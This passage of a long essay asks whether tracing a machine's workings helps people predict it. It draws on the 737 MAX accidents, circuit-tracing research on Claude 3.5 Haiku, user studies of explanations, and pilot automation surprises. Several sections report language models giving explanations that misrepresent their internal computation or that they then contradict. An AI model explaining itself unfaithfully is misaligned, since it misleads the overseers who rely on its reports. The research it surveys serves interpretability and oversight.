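Suppose a parcel-sorting machine sends heavy parcels to lane 2, or to lane 4 if lane 2 is full. For each parcel, it logs the weight, the state of the lanes, the rule that applied and the software version. Yesterday at 10:15 a heavy parcel went to lane 4, and the log shows that lane 2 was full at the time. This fully explains why the parcel went to lane 4. But the log can't show where tomorrow's first heavy parcel will go, because that depends on whether lane 2 is full when the parcel arrives.

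The log also omits rules that were never triggered. If the program sends fragile parcels to lane 7, but none came yesterday, a worker who learned how the machine behaves from the log would not expect the first fragile parcel to go there. Reading the program itself would help, but the worker would still have to consider everything that might happen tomorrow, whereas tracing yesterday's actions only requires following what did happen.

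### Traceable by whom?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after their crews failed to overcome an automatic function called MCAS. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain that the designers meant MCAS to make the MAX's controls feel like those of the previous 737. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

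Part of the trouble came from a switch at the base of the control column. If the autopilot wrongly starts moving the stabiliser to push the nose down, the pilot can pull back on the column, and the switch stops the stabiliser motor. But MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers had the switch disabled whenever MCAS was active. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not tell whether pulling back would stop it, so the aircraft's behaviour looked random, although it was "completely predictable to the designer".

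Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the crew in Indonesia did not know about it. The captain still corrected the stabiliser with a thumb switch after each of 21 activations. Barshi and colleagues think he may not have been fully conscious of doing so. He did not mention the corrections when he handed over control, and the first officer, who may not have known that the aircraft needed them, made too few.

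Describing MCAS in the manual might not have been enough. The crew in Ethiopia supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. In Indonesia, the confusion also began before MCAS was active. A faulty sensor set off a stall warning at take-off, which shook the captain's controls for the rest of the flight, and several other alerts followed within seconds. Even a pilot who understood the system correctly would have had to find the cause under these conditions. Investigators could later work it out from the flight's recordings, without time pressure.

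Calling a system traceable leaves open who can trace it and when. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield lists five groups who need to see into an autonomous system for different reasons: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and wider society. The owner of a care robot should be able to ask why it just did something and get an answer they can understand. An accident investigator needs a log like a flight recorder's, which would be of little use to the owner.

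### Knowing the rules but not the consequences

The designers of MCAS could trace it because they knew its rules and had worked out what followed from them in this case. People often know a machine's rules without having worked out their consequences. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, that it could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". A century later, Turing (1950) replied to a version of this objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise".

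Turing answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry. He thought the objection rested on a false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, which would leave no reason to work anything out.

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, calls this reply "a bit quick". Turing's examples are of events he failed to anticipate. Deeper surprises make people reconsider how they understand the world or their place in it, and Delacroix thinks Lovelace's objection was about something more like these. This criticism has some force against Turing's reply to Lovelace. But it does not affect his point about prediction, because a pilot or a homeowner can get into serious trouble through an ordinary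 failure to anticipate what a machine will do.

Even a small machine can have more combinations of inputs than anyone will trace by hand. An irrigation controller with 20 moisture sensors, each reading either wet or dry, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of readings, even if its rules for opening the main valve fit on one readable page. A technician who takes ten seconds to trace each combination and works eight hours a day, with no days off, would need about a year, while a computer that checks a thousand a second would finish in less than 18 minutes.

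The technician may not need the list. If the rules amount to "open the valve when at least five sensors read dry", the technician can predict what the valve will do in every case by counting the dry sensors. If the rules are a patchwork of exceptions, there may be no such summary, even though each case is just as easy to trace. If the controller also remembers the previous set of readings and its action depends on both sets, there are about 1.1 trillion pairs to check, which would take the same computer about 35 years.

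Cellular automata show the same thing with almost no rules at all. Imagine a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule for producing the next row. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. A black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. Starting from one black cell, the first six rows look like this:

```
.....■
....■■
...■■■
..■■.■
.■■■■■
■■...■
```

In the cellular automaton Rule 110, any cell is easy to trace back because its colour depends only on three cells in the row above. The obvious way to find row 1,000 is to work through the 999 rows before it. A computer can do this almost instantly, but a person who has memorised the rule and looks at the first row will have little idea what row 1,000 looks like. Matthew Cook proved that, given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

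A machine is even harder to predict for someone who does not know its rules. Turing mentions a program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that he wrote for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number. Turing, who knew the rules, could presumably have worked out any reply on paper.

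### What undecidability proves

People sometimes argue that computers are unpredictable because no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This result goes back to a proof Turing published in 1936.

Suppose someone had written a checker that always correctly determined whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When given its own text, the contrary program therefore does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

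Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so this limit applies to it too. No general procedure can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern of cells will ever appear.

But the result is about all programs at once, and people can still predict what some particular programs will do. Anyone can see from Rule 110 that a row of white cells stays white forever, and an engineer can prove that a thermostat's program will never switch on the heating and the cooling together. Developers can also avoid the problem by writing only programs of a kind they know how to check.

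The word "ever" also matters, because a user typically wants to know what a machine will do in the next minute or hour. Someone who has the program, its current state and its inputs can always find that out in principle by running a copy. The copy may take as long as the original, and the inputs may depend on weather or traffic. These are serious obstacles to predicting real machines, but they are unrelated to undecidability.

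### Predictable without a trace

A machine can also be predictable to people who cannot trace it. Suppose a packing plant uses a neural network to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, using photographs always taken under the same lamps. Engineers first test it on 10,000 tomatoes picked at random from those it will handle, and it makes no mistakes. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests), they can be 95% confident that it will misjudge fewer than 0.03% of such tomatoes. A worker who sees a plainly red tomato can be practically certain where it will go, although neither the worker nor the engineers can explain how the network gets from the pixels to "ripe".

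The worker can predict the network's output by looking at the tomato because the network is nearly always right and the worker can also see the right answer. Most patients could not do this with a network that looks for hairline fractures in X-rays. They could learn from its test results how often it was right, but not what it would find in the next X-ray.

Tests also support predictions only about the conditions they covered. If the plant buys new lamps or starts packing a striped variety, the engineers can no longer rely on the 0.03% figure, and without a trace they have little basis for new predictions except more testing. The image classifiers that labeled patterns of static as animals had done very well on ordinary pictures. Causal tracing is appealing partly because it might show in advance where a network will go wrong.

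### Tracing a computation inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. They alternate with layers of artificial neurons, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Most neurons take part in many unrelated jobs, so a researcher learns very little by watching them one by one.

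*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, deals with this by training a second network to imitate the neuron layers. This network, called a cross-layer transcoder, is built from "features", only about a hundred of which are active at any position. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which is easier to read but only approximates the original.

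To study a particular prompt, the researchers measure where the imitation differs from the original and add the differences back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The corrected version then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Next they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

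contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the contributions can be added together. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.4 contributes 0.8 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". If features for "capital" contribute 0.5 and error nodes 0.2, the total is 1.5, and the 0.2 from the error nodes remains unexplained.

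The result is an "attribution graph", a network of features and contributions that can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps only the most influential parts. With the usual settings, it removes about nine in ten features, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less behaviour than the full one. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones.

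In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas.

A graph like this is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing features inside that model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step through Texas affects the answer.

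One of Lindsey and colleagues' cases comes close to forward tracing. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers planted "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. Someone watching these features could presumably guess fairly well how a line would end. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and this kind of foresight covers only a single line of verse.

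### How much the traces explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe in detail are successes, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Other figures measure how well the readable parts can stand in for the model. Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement for a small 18-layer model without error nodes, and it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. This was a fairly hard test because they left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compares four ways of building transcoders. In the best of them, 61.7% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passed through features without touching an error node. The same transcoder got 90.2% on a more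 lenient score that takes each connection separately. The two scores are closer than they look because losses compound over several steps. If 90% of the influence at each step comes from features, only about 59% will have come through features alone after five steps (0.9⁵).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the same month, gives a higher share for circuits, which are sets of internal parts that together produce some behaviour. It reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, but gives no source. Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary by disabling it, and whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else. According to the survey, a small circuit rarely passes both tests, because networks often have several routes to the same result. The parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases, so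 an explanation based on the circuit could miss the cases where a warning would be most useful to a user.

These figures come from different models and from prompts or behaviours that researchers chose to study, so none of them is a share of everything a model does. The graphs are also incomplete, because they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the attention layers moved it.

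The corrected replacement model matches the original perfectly because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so the match doesn't count in a graph's favour. In related work with a similar method, removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the readable part was not enough on its own. The corrections are also specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, so an attribution graph is mostly a backward trace of a single answer. If the user replaces Dallas with another city, the researchers have to calculate a new graph.

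Some features found in one trace also appear in others. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that is active when it adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model had to supply the year for volume 36 in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When they swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998. Someone who had traced both tasks could expect a fault in the first feature to produce wrong dates in a bibliography, which nobody would expect from looking at sums alone.

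### Why a model's written reasoning may not be a trace

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but its explanation can differ from what the trace shows. When Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59, their graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

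Schoolchildren learn to add this way, and a lot of text describes it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating such text, but learned to do them separately, by settling on whatever internal calculations gave the right results. There is therefore no particular reason for the explanation to match the calculation.

In this case the explanation came after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first. Since a model takes its own earlier text as input, these written steps can affect the answer, but they may leave out other things that affect it. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas without writing the word "Texas", and a model that writes pages of reasoning can still do some of its reasoning without writing it down. It may also write steps that support an answer it would have given anyway.

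One way to check whether a model depends on a step in its written reasoning is to alter the step and see whether the answer changes, much as researchers do with features. If the answer stays the same when a key step is replaced with a false one, the model may not have depended on that step. The test is not conclusive, because the model may have corrected the error.

Lindsey and colleagues say that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model, and that relying on it in medical diagnosis may therefore be unacceptable. Even a complete log of the text does not solve this problem, because it is not a record of what caused the model's answer. The text can still help people predict what a model will do. If an AI agent writes that it is about to delete some old files, the person watching has been warned, whether or not the reasons it gives are the real ones.

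## Whether seeing the workings helps people predict

The first premise of the argument for oversight is that tracing a machine's workings lets its user predict what it will do. This is much broader than predicting one action, as a person can when an AI agent announces that it is about to delete some files. Researchers have tested versions of the premise by showing people some of a machine's workings and counting how often they then predict its behaviour correctly.

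### The simulation test

Researchers call such an experiment a simulation test because participants have to simulate the machine in their heads. They study example inputs with the machine's outputs, then predict its outputs for new inputs. Their score is the share of predictions that match the machine's actual output, even when that output is wrong.

Researchers can easily design such a test badly. An explanation of the same case that people are predicting may give away the output. If the machine is usually right, people can also score well by ignoring its workings and finding the right answer themselves. A high score doesn't show that the explanation helped unless the researchers know how well people would have done without it.

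Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests to avoid these problems. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so people could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

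Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of small neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive, or whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. One kind of explanation, LIME, lists the features of an input that most influenced the output and gives each a weight. Another shows a similar case, or "prototype", that the network relied on.

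Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census data. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the census data but by only one on the reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by nearly ten points. No other improvement was statistically significant, and combining several explanations did not clearly help. The two significant results are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers made twenty such comparisons and about one would look significant by chance alone. The experiment could also have missed some useful effects, because the margins of error were around nine points either way.

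One of the reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. A network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network rated it negative. An explanation method called Anchor had produced the rule that reviews like this one are very likely to be rated positive if they contain "bittersweet". Participants needed to know what would change the rating, but the rule only covered when it would stay the same, so it didn't help them with a review that lacked the word. After seeing explanations of various kinds, they got seven out of thirteen predictions right.

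### A model small enough to show

Explanations like these only approximate what a neural network does, so perhaps people would do better if they could see the actual workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with a model simple enough to show in full. The model predicted the prices of New York apartments by multiplying each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, by a fixed number and adding up the results.

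Four online experiments had 3,800 participants in total. Some used a model based only on the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others used one with eight features. Some could see the numbers inside the model, while others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the two models' predictions were practically identical, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

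People who could see inside the two-feature model guessed its predictions better than the other groups did, which is good evidence for the premise. But people who could see inside the eight-feature model did worse than every other group, including those who could see none of the numbers. The researchers had not planned this comparison, though they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices. Both groups that could see inside a model had a complete trace and could have calculated its predictions exactly by hand, but few people were likely to do eight multiplications for each apartment.

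The experiments also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 higher than one with a single bathroom and the same floor area. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who could not, although seeing it might have helped them spot the error.

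Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. In an experiment where everyone wrote down their own estimates before hearing about the model, people who could see the numbers also corrected the model better. Seeing a model's workings can help people predict its output but also make them less likely to notice when the output is wrong.

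### What pilots can explain

An airliner's automation has many more rules than the apartment model, but its pilots train for years, so they are a fair test of Scharre's claim that a trained user can predict an automated machine. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots short descriptions of events in which the automation worked properly but did something the crew had not expected, and asked them why it had happened. Of the 202 pilots who took part, 178 returned usable questionnaires, each covering three of the five events.

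| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Overshot the line of approach to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight on after take-off when the pilot ordered a turn | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | 21% |

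The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures match the numbers of pilots in its results table, not the percentages.

Most pilots could explain the overshoot, which could also happen to someone flying by hand. The next two events have no equivalent in manual flying. For example, the aircraft that kept climbing had already entered a mode for levelling off at the old altitude, and it did not respond to new instructions in that mode. The last two events depended on the flight management computer's calculations, which the pilots could not see.

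Pilots' rank, flying hours and source of training had no detectable relationship to how well they explained the events. Captains had flown 10,854 hours on average and first officers 2,418. Fewer than one in twenty pilots said they knew only a little about automation.

The pilots surveyed were asked to explain events afterwards, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. A pilot might also know from habit, without knowing why, that an aircraft will not turn immediately after take-off. Still, pilots who cannot explain an event after hearing exactly what happened would probably not have predicted it from the rules. In all five cases the aircraft followed rules, and someone who knew them and had the computer's data could have predicted what it would do. For much of this behaviour, training and experience had not equipped the average pilot to do so.

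### Explanations that language models write

Users of a language model can ask it to explain its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues adapted the counterfactual test to such explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A person reads a model's answer and explanation, then infers how the model would answer a related question, or decides that the explanation doesn't give enough information to tell. A good explanation should be precise, meaning that these inferences match what the model does, and general, meaning that it supports inferences about other inputs. If only precision counted, an explanation that supported a single safe inference could get a perfect score.

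*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in this method. The method did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanation, and some of the related questions depended on facts the explanation could not be expected to cover. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person would have to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

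Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people's predictions with and without explanations. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions, such as whether some birds fly, after seeing its answer to a similar question, such as whether all birds do. When the volunteers could also read GPT-4's explanation of that earlier answer, their accuracy rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about fifteen more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The volunteers did no better with explanations on two of the seven kinds of follow-up question, although Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy.

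The volunteers also wrote down how they had made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would not think most pupils were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can draw people away from a correct prediction.

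Most of the tests published in 2026 use other language models as the predictors because this is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the substitution may greatly affect the results. In the same study, explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model, about 31 for a weaker one, and two for the volunteers. The models' yes-or-no predictions agreed with the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Tests with models can show that an explanation contains useful information, but a person reading it may not pick up much of that information.

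With this caveat, the best results in favour of self-explanations come from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models predicted the original model's answer about a similar case that differed in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated the gain in the same way as a skill score, using accuracy without the explanation as the baseline. Across the models tested, gains ranged from 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

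These explanations clearly helped the predictors, but they may not have worked as traces. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by less. The researchers reasonably conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original's workings. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reading a sensible argument for the answer, whether or not the model reached the answer that way.

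Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

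The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no gain when five models predicted the answers of two Qwen models, one small and one large. Explanations from specially trained versions of the two models helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the choice of tasks. This seems plausible, since an answer about a patient described by a short list of features can depend on relatively few things.

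### Which traces help

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on one task. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

| Explanation of the first answer | Improvement in exact predictions (percentage points) |
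|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential evidence reworded by another model | about 2 |
| The most influential single word | −1 to 1 |

The rewording made the evidence easier to read but much less useful for prediction than quoting the sentence. A single word usually lacked the context GPT-5-mini needed.

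Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but partly because it contained information about the passage. Reading Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted Llama's own answers, and by 18 points when it predicted those of the other two models. In one case, GPT-5-mini read in the reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office had been founded. Any careful reader of the passage might have noticed that it didn't mention the Eastern office. In Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4 and two other models, explanations written after the answer helped the model predictors slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. The ranking in the table may therefore apply only to questions about a given text.

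These experiments support a narrower version of the premise, that a trace helps people predict a machine if it gives them a rule they can apply in their heads and they can see the inputs the rule needs. The two-feature apartment model met both conditions. The eight-feature model had too many numbers for most people to use, and the flight management computer relied on data that pilots could not see. An explanation of a single output often gives the reason for that output but no rule. That may be what an accident investigator needs, but a user who wants to know what the machine will do next has to guess which other cases the reason applies to.

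### Feeling able to predict

Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident and only slightly more accurate. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, studied this gap directly. They developed a questionnaire to measure perceived predictability. Users rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, and the score is the average:

- The system behaves predictably.
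- I can tell which responses it is likely to give.
- I have seen enough responses to predict its behaviour.
- I know from its past responses how it is likely to respond to me.
- I can tell the reasons for its decisions.
- Its behaviour has a consistent pattern.

The first pair of statements covers predictability overall, the second covers epistemic uncertainty (whether the user has seen enough), and the third covers aleatory uncertainty (whether the system is random). The researchers narrowed down 60 candidate statements with the help of six experts and 25 crowdworkers. They then tested the questionnaire on 200 people who had seen an invented system sort coloured shapes into two classes. An erratic version of the system scored about two points lower than a consistent one, so the questionnaire can detect large differences in randomness.

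The statement about reasons is an odd one to include because it concerns tracing more than prediction. An explanation might raise the score by making people feel they know the reasons, even if they feel no better able to predict. This is less of a worry because people who agreed strongly with one statement tended to agree with the others.

For the main experiment, Schuff and colleagues recruited another 200 crowdworkers and built a simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It gave each word a score, added the scores and labeled the review positive if the total was above zero. It handled negation badly, so it labeled "Wasn't good..." positive and "Not bad!" negative. Participants saw 20 examples, half of them wrong, and then predicted the program's decisions on new sentences. The program was wrong on half of these too, so people who answered with their own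 judgment of each sentence would predict its decisions correctly about half the time.

There were eight groups of 25 people. Six groups worked with the program as described. Two of these saw no explanation, two saw a heatmap that highlighted the influential words, and two saw a bar chart with the same information. In each pair, one group could also type in its own sentences. The remaining two groups saw no explanations and worked with versions of the program that added a medium or high level of random noise to the word scores.

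People who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than people who saw bar charts of the same information, by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. This difference disappeared among people who tried out their own sentences. Format had no significant effect on how many predictions were correct. Accuracy was an estimated four or five percentage points higher with heatmaps or bar charts than with no explanation, but the margin of error was about six points, so a small benefit remains possible. Schuff and colleagues mention a 2025 meta-analysis by Felix Haag that also found no significant difference between types of explanation, though it looked at how well people performed tasks with AI help, not how well they predicted the AI.

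Noise had the opposite effect. People made significantly fewer correct predictions about the noisy versions, and some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because nobody can predict random noise. But people did not find these versions significantly less predictable, even though the examples included repeated sentences to show whether the program was consistent.

Across all 200 participants, the correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was practically zero (r = 0.050). The abstract's claim that perceived predictability predicts correctness comes instead from a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for the other measurements. In that model, people who found the program more predictable did somewhat better, and people who trusted it more did worse. Perceived predictability and trust were correlated (r = 0.558), so their effects may have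 largely cancelled out in the simple correlation. People's sense that they can predict a machine may therefore be somewhat informative, but the questionnaire score alone would not have shown who was good at predicting this one.

Among the pilots, those who thought the flight management system was more predictable did give better explanations. The pilots based their opinions on thousands of hours of experience, whereas the crowdworkers had seen 20 examples.

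Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did, yet people trusted it less with heatmaps than with bar charts or no explanation. People who enjoy thinking hard found the program more predictable (r = 0.248), but their predictions were no better. People who took longer over their predictions made better ones.

The program was much simpler than a language model, and its explanations were accurate by design. Crowdworkers may also care less about predicting a machine than people who depend on it do. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. It also did not test explanations and noise together, so it does not show whether an explanation would have helped people notice the noise.

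But other studies have found a similar gap. Hase and Bansal asked participants how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

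One likely reason for the gap is that people judge an explanation by whether it makes sense of the case in front of them, even though it may not apply to the next one. Schuff and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people may mistake familiarity with the subject for knowledge of the program. People have their own opinions about whether a restaurant review is positive, but not about whether a blue circle belongs in class A or class B. With the coloured shapes, they had only the system's behaviour to go on, and they noticed when it was erratic.

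## How automation surprises arise

People who overestimate how well they can predict a machine may discover their mistake only when it does something they did not expect. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings discussed these automation surprises in a 1997 handbook chapter. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter apply the term to situations in which the autoflight system (the autopilot and the computers that guide it) surprises the crew by something it does or fails to do. Pilots describing such incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

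The process starts well before the surprise, with a mismatch between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it will actually do. A pilot may have pressed the wrong button, or the system may have changed mode by itself. Often nobody notices at first, and the surprise comes when the aircraft visibly does something the crew did not expect.

### Startle, malfunction and error

Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense and possibly threatening. It begins within about a tenth of a second with a reflex such as a blink or hunched shoulders, and a general stress response follows if the threat persists. Surprise is a reaction to an event that does not fit what the person believed, and it can be calm. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a count of incident reports to a US database from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 described surprise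 and 134 described startle.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise in a flight simulator. Each of 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a light propeller aircraft. In one, lightning struck with a flash and a bang after the weather report had mentioned thunderstorms, which should startle people without surprising them much. In another, the main display went black, which should do the reverse. During the flights, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots responded more slowly when they reported more startle, but the researchers found no significant link between response speed and surprise. This result might not apply to automation surprises, because an autopilot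 in an unexpected mode may take more thought to understand than a dark screen.

A malfunction can cause an automation surprise, for example when a sensor fails and the autopilot switches itself off. A surprise can also occur when the system works as designed, as Scharre's thermostat did when it let his house heat up to 84 degrees.

User error can also cause surprise. If a pilot enters a controller's new route incorrectly, the crew may not be surprised until minutes later, when the aircraft turns the wrong way. Users who have made no mistake can be surprised too, as 737 MAX pilots could be because the manuals left out MCAS.

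### The conditions for a surprise

Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions coincide:

1. The machine acts without an immediately preceding command from the user.
2. The user's mental model of the machine has gaps.
3. The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Automatic action, a user's incomplete knowledge of the system, and poor feedback may each be harmless alone. Central heating that comes on by itself at seven every morning does not surprise a household that knows the schedule. A guest who doesn't know the schedule still has warning if the display reads "heating starts at 7:00". A guest who doesn't know the schedule and sees a blank display is likely to be surprised.

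The gaps in pilots' models usually concern how the modes behave rather than engineering details. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) argue that for each mode a pilot needs to know what it controls, where it gets its aircraft data and its targets, and what it does when it reaches a target. The pilot also has to keep this knowledge up to date during the flight by finding the right displays and reading them correctly.

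Weak feedback delays the surprise. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally notice a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. For example, they notice when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. The automation also tends to need the most attention when the flight is already busy or in trouble.

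### "Oops, it didn't arm"

A well-documented example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and the MD-88, two related airliners. Everett Palmer reported the case, and Rushby (2002) analysed it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

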